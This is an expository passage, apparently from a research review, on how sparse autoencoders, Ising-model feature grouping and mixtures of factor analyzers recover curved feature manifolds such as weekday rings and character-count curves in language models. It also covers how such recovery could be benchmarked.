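Most benchmarks for sparse autoencoders treat every feature as a single direction. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates artificial activations from known directions and pairs each one with a learned direction. Its main recovery score is the average absolute cosine similarity of these pairs. This score can be low even when an autoencoder has found a circle perfectly. For example, if the known directions are two perpendicular directions in the circle's plane, and the autoencoder learns two that are rotated by 45 degrees within that plane, it has recovered the whole plane but scores only 0.71.

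Artificial data are still useful, because good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. Three types of autoencoder explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of these directions. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses artificial data to check whether other benchmarks' scores reflect how well an autoencoder recovers the true features.

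The closest existing benchmark for curves is the one by Bhalla and colleagues. It contains eight types of shape, including circles, helices, spheres and line segments, in six versions each. Every data point is the sum of one point from each of four shapes, plus a little noise. If m is what one shape contributes to a data point, and m̂ is the reconstruction of m from only n learned directions, the score is

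R² = 1 − Σ‖m − m̂‖² / Σ‖m − m̄‖²

where m̄ is the average of m. A score near 1 when n equals the shape's ambient dimension, such as two for a circle, means that a compact group of directions contains the shape. The benchmark uses the true contributions to choose the n directions, however, so the score shows that such a group exists, not that a method without labels could find it.

This benchmark is also easier than a language model. The 48 shapes need 126 dimensions in total, and the space has 128, so they hardly have to share dimensions. They appear independently of one another and with almost no noise. None of them is a ring of separate clusters or a helix with several periods, and no two are related the way character count and line width are. The benchmark also has no language model on which to test whether a shape matters.

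### Scoring a method on the known cases

Researchers could use the known cases to fill some of these gaps. They could run a method on ordinary text without giving it information about weekdays, numbers or line lengths, then use labels to score its output. Five measurements would cover most of the requirements.

The first is whether the method finds the right subspace. Let V be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the reference subspace, and let U be the same for the m dimensions that the method returns. The overlap is

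O = (1/k)·‖Uᵀ·V‖²

where the squared norm adds up the squares of all the entries. O is 1 if the returned subspace contains the whole reference and 0 if the two are perpendicular. A random plane in GPT-2 small would score about 2/768, or 0.003. Because a method could score 1 by returning all 768 dimensions, researchers should also report the result with m in place of k.

The reference may be wrong, since it is fitted to labels. In Mistral 7B, the plane from an ordinary probe stopped working two layers away, while the plane from clustering still worked. Judging methods by their overlap with the probe's plane might therefore have counted against the better one.

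Order is easier to score. Gupta and colleagues found that the shortest closed tour through their seven weekday averages always followed the calendar. They needed labels only to compute the averages. A method that returns its own clusters could find the shortest tour through them in the same way, and researchers would need the names of the days only to check the result. For a long open curve such as the character count, a rank correlation between position and value would be more informative than requiring perfect order.

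Held-out values test whether a method has learned more than the points it was fitted to. Researchers could exclude all text in which the count is between 60 and 70 characters, run the method on the rest, and check whether activations from the excluded text fall in the gap between those for lower and higher counts. The days of the week are less suitable, because a held-out day placed at random among the other six would land in the right gap one time in six.

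Interventions should test the curve's shape as well as the subspace that contains it. Moving an activation along the curve should change the model's output as predicted, and moving it the same distance off the curve should not have the same effect. One can report an intervention's effect as a fraction of the effect of replacing the whole activation, as with the number helix in GPT-J.

Measuring the rate of false finds requires a different control from the one Tiblias and colleagues used. They shuffled the labels, which would not change the shapes returned by a method that never receives labels. Researchers would instead have to disrupt the activations, for example by shuffling each principal component separately across tokens. This preserves how much each component varies but destroys the relationship between the two coordinates of a circle. Researchers could also run the method on data from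 SynthSAEBench, where every true feature is a single direction, so any curve the method reports is a false find.

The test cases should include more than the calendar and numbers. Bhalla and colleagues assembled labelled data for nine quantities in Llama-3.1-8B, including temperature, formality and sentence length, and *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* provides fitted curves for release dates. The method's designers should leave some cases unused until it is finished, or they may tune it to find weekdays. If a method reports 60 curves in a real model and 50 in comparable data that contain none, most of the curves it reports in the model are probably false, even if it correctly finds the weekdays.

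## How well do existing methods without labels recover these curves?

Bhalla and colleagues tried to assemble curves from the features of a sparse autoencoder, using only information about which features are active on the same tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, their method recovered temperature, colours and political bias. It also recovered a scale of scientific uncertainty, which nobody had been looking for. They do not report that it found the days of the week, and they did not test it on the months, the number helix or the character count.

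### How an autoencoder divides up a curve

Ideally, an autoencoder would reserve a small group of directions for each curve, with the same group active at every point on it, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. A curve with ambient dimension k should then need only k directions. They prove that capture follows if the dictionary contains k directions that span the curve's subspace, the reconstruction is good, and every pair of directions in the dictionary has a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). This limit is 0.33 for a circle and 0.09 for a curve in six dimensions, such as the character count. These conditions are strict, and the proof also replaces the trained encoder with an idealised search for the best directions.

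An autoencoder can instead tile a curve, so that different features cover different stretches. The team calls this shattering when the stretches hardly overlap and only one or a few features are active at a time. In dilution, several features cover each stretch, and the set of active features changes gradually along the curve.

On artificial data, how well autoencoders captured the shapes depended on how many features could be active at once. The team trained autoencoders with 512 directions on their benchmark of 48 known shapes and varied this number from 3 to 25. The autoencoders captured the shapes best with about four active features, which is also the number of shapes in each data point. With fewer, unrelated shapes had to share directions, and with more, many redundant features covered each shape. Nobody knows how many concepts are present at a typical token of a language model, so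 this result does not show how many active features to allow there.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the team trained 25 autoencoders of five types at layer 19, with 32,768 or 65,536 dictionary features each, and kept the autoencoders that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. For each labelled quantity, they selected the most useful directions one at a time and measured how much of the shape the selection could reconstruct. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of directions exceeded the shape's ambient dimension, then levelled off, which indicates dilution. Many of the features still responded to a limited range of values. For example, different features dominated near different days of the week.

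The feature directions learned by different autoencoders also matched only weakly, but the autoencoders' activity on points from one known shape matched strongly. The autoencoders therefore seem to preserve the same shapes but divide them up differently, which is a good reason to study groups of features rather than single ones.

### Five ways to group features

To reassemble a curve, a method has to decide which features belong together. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures for a pair of features i and j:

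- decoder similarity, the cosine of the angle between their directions
- conditional co-activation, the share of tokens with i active on which j is active too
- correlation between the strengths of their activity
- pointwise mutual information, log[P(i and j) / (P(i)·P(j))], which compares how often both are active with what chance would predict
- the Ising coupling, which estimates the direct link between the two after accounting for all the other features

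Engels and colleagues had used decoder similarity to find the calendar circles.

To compare the measures, the team used labels to choose the three most relevant features for each concept (colours, days and temperature), giving nine features and 36 pairs. A good measure should show strong links for the nine pairs within a concept and weak links for the other 27. In the team's plots, Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the concepts most clearly, while decoder similarity and correlation failed to separate them. The team did not class pointwise mutual information as either a success or a failure.

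This test was small and probably easy. A token that names a colour rarely names a day or a temperature as well, so features for these concepts should rarely be active together. Days and months would be harder to separate because they often occur in the same sentences. The test also left out the tens of thousands of other features in the dictionary, any of which could end up in the wrong group.

It may also have put decoder similarity at a disadvantage. Suppose the three chosen features represented Monday, Wednesday and Friday on an evenly spaced ring. Monday and Wednesday would have a cosine similarity of −0.22, and Monday and Friday −0.90, so no pair would look related without the days in between to link them.

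Conditional co-activation was one of the two most successful measures, even though it can't detect when two features tend not to be active together. The three features for each concept must therefore often have been active together. The comparison shows that this measure works for overlapping features, but it doesn't show whether any of the five measures can assemble a curve from features that are rarely active together.

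### How the Ising model works

The Ising model comes from physics, where it describes a magnet as a set of atoms that each point up or down and influence one another. Neuroscientists have since used it to study which neurons fire together. Here, dictionary features take the place of the atoms. The state s_i is +1 if feature i is active on a token and −1 if it is not. The model gives each combination of states the probability

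p(s) ∝ exp(Σ h_i·s_i + Σ J_ij·s_i·s_j)

The first sum runs over all features and the second over all pairs. The number h_i accounts for how common feature i is, and the coupling J_ij describes the link between features i and j.

With every other feature held fixed, changing j from inactive to active multiplies the odds that i is active by exp(4·J_ij), where J_ij is their coupling. A coupling of 0.5 multiplies these odds by about 7.4, and a coupling of −0.5 divides them by the same factor. If the coupling is zero, j provides no further information about i once the states of all other features are known.

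This lets the model discount indirect links. For example, features for "Fahrenheit" and "forecast" may often be active together only because both words occur in weather reports. If the dictionary has a feature for weather reports, that feature can explain the pattern, and the coupling between the other two can be close to zero. Without such a feature, the two may still appear directly linked.

Bhalla and colleagues describe the full procedure for their artificial data:

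1. Run the autoencoder on many activations and record which features are active, ignoring how strongly.
2. Fit the numbers h_i and J_ij so that they predict each feature's state from the states of all the others. A penalty discourages couplings that the data don't support.
3. Treat the absolute size of each coupling as the strength of a link in a network. Divide the network into groups with the Louvain method, which looks for sets of features with strong links inside the set and weak links to the rest.
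4. Apply PCA to the activity within each group, and check whether a few components hold most of the variance, as one would expect for a low-dimensional shape.

The groups, found without labels, matched the true shapes on the artificial data, most clearly when the autoencoder allowed 8 to 16 active features.

The third step ignores the sign of a coupling because features of the same curve can have couplings of either sign. The couplings are mostly positive in a captured curve, where all the features are active together, and mostly negative in a shattered curve, where the features are active at different times. If each of the ten features for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku had a positive coupling with its neighbours and a negative one with all the others, nine of the 45 pairs would be positive and 36 negative. A method that looked only for features that are active together would miss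 most of these links.

The Louvain method places each feature in only one group, which is a problem for features that take part in several shapes (Bhalla and colleagues call this "mixed selectivity"). They expect clear groups when a curve is captured or shattered, but not when it is diluted. Their method is therefore least reliable for the dilution they found in Llama, where it is most needed. They call this kind of analysis "a workaround, not a solution".

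### What the method recovered in Llama

The team applied the procedure to one of their Llama autoencoders, which has 32,768 dictionary features, about 64 of them active per token. Temperature, colours and political bias appeared as separate groups with coherent shapes. Another group seemed to represent the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. This group best shows the appeal of a label-free method, because few researchers would have thought to collect prompts that vary in measurement error.

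The team had labelled data for nine quantities, including the three known shapes. The team does not report whether the method also found the other six, which include days, years and age, or give a score for how completely it recovered the three. It classifies temperature and political bias as simple one-dimensional scales, so colours are the only clearly multi-dimensional shape of the three. Hues form a loop, and a further dimension represents lightness.

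These groups were formed without labels, but someone still had to recognise what each one represented. The labelled plots provided a reference for the known shapes, whereas there were no independent labels for checking the scientific uncertainty interpretation. The team's interventions don't test the groups either, because they steered the model between averages computed from labelled prompts. It is therefore unclear whether Llama uses the uncertainty scale.

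Weekdays might be difficult for this method, plausibly because their features are too rare for a lack of overlap to be informative. If one feature represents Monday, another represents Tuesday, and each is active on one token in 10,000, they would be active together only about once in 100 million tokens even if they were unrelated. The absence of overlap is therefore very weak evidence that they belong to the same concept. Features that overlap are easier to link, because even a few shared tokens are far more than chance would predict.

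Years should in principle be easier to recover. A year such as 1913 activates both a last-digit feature and a decade feature, so the two sets of features overlap much more than rare, unrelated features would. Couplings could therefore connect them. But the team does not report recovering the years.

After finding a group of features, a researcher has to decide how to plot it. Engels and colleagues added up the contributions of the features in a cluster. For colours and days, Bhalla and colleagues got a more faithful picture by projecting the whole activation onto the subspace spanned by the group's directions. This projection also includes whatever the autoencoder assigned to other features or failed to reconstruct. Bhalla and colleagues used labels to choose the features for this test, but the projection requires only the directions.

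### Could one curve use up the dictionary?

A larger dictionary might make a curve harder to recover by dividing it into ever smaller pieces. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, investigated whether this could also prevent an autoencoder from learning rarer concepts. They treat training as a problem of sharing out N directions. If feature i is present on a share p_i of tokens and receives n_i directions, the best allocation minimises

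Σ p_i·L_i(n_i), with Σ n_i = N

where L_i(n) is the loss that remains with n directions. For an ordinary feature with a single direction of its own, one dictionary feature is enough and a second brings no benefit. On a curve, however, each extra direction may allow a slightly finer tiling. A small improvement on a very common curve can then be worth more than learning a rare feature for the first time.

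Suppose the loss for every feature falls as n^(−β), and the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−(1+α)). If α is smaller than β, the number of different features the autoencoder learns grows in proportion to N. The problem arises if β is smaller than α, because that number then grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), and common curves take up a growing share of the dictionary.

Michaud and colleagues ran a simulation in which only the most common feature was a curve and α was 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, a dictionary with 100 million directions learned only 3 million features, and the other 97 million directions all went to the curve.

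The simulation assumes that finer tiling keeps reducing the loss, but in training, whether it did depended on the shape. On an artificial circle, the loss kept falling until the autoencoder had dozens of directions. On some hollow spheres in higher dimensions, it was still falling at 10,000 directions. But when the distance from the centre also varied, the loss levelled off once the number of directions reached about twice the ambient dimension. For a circle, this means about four directions, one for each end of two perpendicular axes.

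Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument that the problem may not arise in practice, because real features also vary in strength. The weekday clusters found by Engels and colleagues showed such variation. The argument is less reassuring for curves like the character count, which has one intrinsic dimension but ripples through several others. Michaud and colleagues are unsure how autoencoders would divide up such curves as dictionaries grow.

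They also tried to estimate α from Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. In two of these autoencoders, the frequency of the dictionary features fell roughly as i^(−0.57) and i^(−0.74), and they inferred an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But by their own formula these exponents should equal 1 + α, which would make α negative and put the autoencoders outside the harmful range. Either way, the estimate is weak because dictionary features can differ in frequency from the model's own features, particularly if several dictionary features share a curve.

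A more direct check is to look for directions that are nearly identical. If an autoencoder spread 26 or more directions evenly around a circle, neighbours would have a cosine similarity above 0.97. Michaud and colleagues found few such pairs in the Gemma Scope autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Some autoencoders had between 10 and 100 features with a neighbour this close. In the one they examined further, every one of those neighbours was inactive across more than 250 million tokens, so the pairs were not tiling anything. These autoencoders are therefore unlikely to have used a large share of their features on a single circle. They could still have tiled a circle more coarsely, with seven or ten directions, or tiled a shape with more dimensions, where neighbours can be further apart.

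The most relevant evidence from a known curve is that crosscoders of different sizes divided up the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku in much the same way. The character count should be especially prone to the problem, because it is present at almost every token and the allocation model favours common features. Yet Gurnee and colleagues identified only ten features for it in a dictionary of 10 million.

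The search by Gurnee and colleagues could have missed narrower or weaker features. Some of the features they found also split according to line width, which shows that a dictionary can divide a curve further by combining it with a second quantity. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real autoencoders waste directions on curves, and the character count result does not settle this in general because it covers only one curve in one model.

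Even moderate tiling makes a model harder to explain. If ten features for the character count each interacted with ten for the line width, a diagram could need up to 100 links to show an interaction that a single rotation of one curve onto the other describes. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax".

### Regions and subspaces instead of directions

Some methods avoid the problem of regrouping directions by starting with larger units. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, describe a language model's activations with a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model from the 1990s. It divides activation space into regions and describes the variation within each region by a small number of local directions. For an activation x in region k,

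x = μ_k + W_k·z + ε

Here μ_k is the centre of the region, the columns of W_k are its local directions, z gives the position along them, and ε is noise. Training finds the centres, local directions and noise level that make the observed activations most probable. It uses no concept labels, but the researchers choose how many regions and local directions to use.

The team trained 12 such mixtures on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B, with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and ten local directions in each. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts. Others covered a broad theme, such as film genres.

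A curve that is too bent to fit in one region could appear as a series of neighbouring regions, each covering a nearly straight piece. The team used a language model to compare each of 670 regions with its three nearest neighbours. At least one neighbour shared the region's main theme in 61 per cent of cases, and all three did in 20 per cent. This shows that themes often extend over several regions, but not that the regions lie along a curve. Neighbouring regions for happiness and surprise, for example, could share a theme without following any order.

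Shafran and colleagues also tested whether the mixtures contain information that the models use. The mixtures did better than sparse autoencoders in all six comparisons on a benchmark that involves changing what a model treats as the continent, country or language of a place. For continents in Llama, the mixtures scored 81.6 and the autoencoders scored 70.6. The benchmark uses labels to select the relevant parts of each mixture, so this was not a label-free search. None of the benchmarks involves the calendar circles, the number helix or the counting curves.

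The weekday circle might suit this method fairly well. The seven days seem to be separate states, so each could have its own region, and the distances between the centres could reveal the ring. Alternatively, the ten local directions of a single region could be enough to contain the whole ring. The mixture would then describe the weekdays as a smooth cloud around a centre, and someone would still have to plot the points in the right plane to see the ring.

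The character count is likely to be harder. Regions tend to form around words and topics, but a count of 42 can occur with almost any of them. The same counting curve would therefore have to appear in thousands of regions, and in each it would compete for the ten local directions with everything else that varies there. Nothing in the mixture would connect these copies. A dictionary feature can be active on any word, so a sparse autoencoder can represent the count with the same ten features throughout.

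Classical methods for finding curves usually assume that each data point lies on only one curve, but an activation can combine a point on the weekday ring with contributions from many other features. Giving every combination of day and hour its own region would take 7 × 24 = 168 regions, whereas representing days and hours separately would take only 7 + 24 = 31 features. Bhalla and colleagues prove a related result for dictionaries that represent activations as averages of fixed points. These points cover combinations of features and generally do not lie on any single feature's curve. Mixtures of factor analyzers partly avoid this problem because the local directions around a day can represent the hour, but each day may then need its own copy of those directions.

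Shafran and colleagues write that sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately than the mixtures in every setting, but their figures show a lower error for the largest mixture at two of the four layers. Bhalla and colleagues trained a mixture at layer 19 of Llama that explained only about 55 per cent of the variance.

Another approach divides the dimensions of activation space rather than the activations. Shafran and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Huang and Hahn that proposes a way to partition the space into subspaces without using labels. Ideally, one subspace would be the plane of the weekday circle, and a researcher could examine it separately from other features. But if the subspaces don't overlap, the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small have room for at most 384 planes. A model that represents more features than this would have to place several in the same subspace. Shafran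 and colleagues describe the method only briefly and don't mention a test on the calendar, number or counting curves.

Dictionaries could also have curved or multi-dimensional units from the start. Bhalla and colleagues argue that current autoencoders lack these because they are trained to reconstruct accurately, whether or not the pieces of a shape stay together. They cite a 2025 paper by Dooms and Gauderis on finding manifolds with bilinear autoencoders, but do not include that method in their comparison.

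### Results on the known curves, and the work that remains

The following table shows what the main studies report for the curves that people found by hand:

| Method | Days and months | Number helix | Counting curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering by direction (Engels and colleagues) | Found both rings in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B | No result reported | No result reported |
| Ising grouping (Bhalla and colleagues) | Separated label-chosen day features from two other concepts, but no ring reported from the unlabelled search; months not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
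| Crosscoder features (Gurnee and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | Learned ten features for the character count, which the team gathered using labels |
| Mixtures of factor analyzers (Shafran and colleagues) | Not in the benchmarks | Not in the benchmarks | Not in the benchmarks |

Decoder similarity, the oldest of these methods, therefore still has the clearest result for calendar curves. These studies don't show whether it is the best measure in general, because none of them ran the methods on the same dictionary and scored them on the same curves. The Ising method may do better on curves whose features overlap, and clustering by direction may do better on weekdays, where only one value usually applies at a time.

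The newer methods have covered few layers so far. Bhalla and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 500 million tokens but searched only one layer of one model. Shafran and colleagues covered two layers in each of two models and used 100 million activations for each mixture. Searching a whole model would require repeating this work at every layer, then identifying which shapes are the same curve at different layers.

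Fitting the Ising model also takes much more computation as the dictionary grows, because the number of possible couplings rises with the square of the number of features. The 512 features in the artificial test form about 131,000 pairs. The 32,768 in the Llama autoencoder form about 537 million, and the 10 million in the crosscoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku would form about 50 trillion. A practical search at that size would have to skip most pairs, for example by considering only features that are sometimes active on the same token. This would discard the links between features that are never active together, which are the links that join the pieces of a shattered curve.

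Language models can take over some of the inspection. Shafran and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to decide whether a region was broad or narrow, and its answers agreed perfectly with those of three people on 29 regions. It was harder to decide whether a local direction captured a difference in meaning or in form. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, people scored 0.29 with one another, and the model averaged 0.44 with them. Neither task required recognising a curve. To do that, a person or model would have to compare texts from several points along the shape and work out what changes between them, which is especially difficult for a quantity like the character count.
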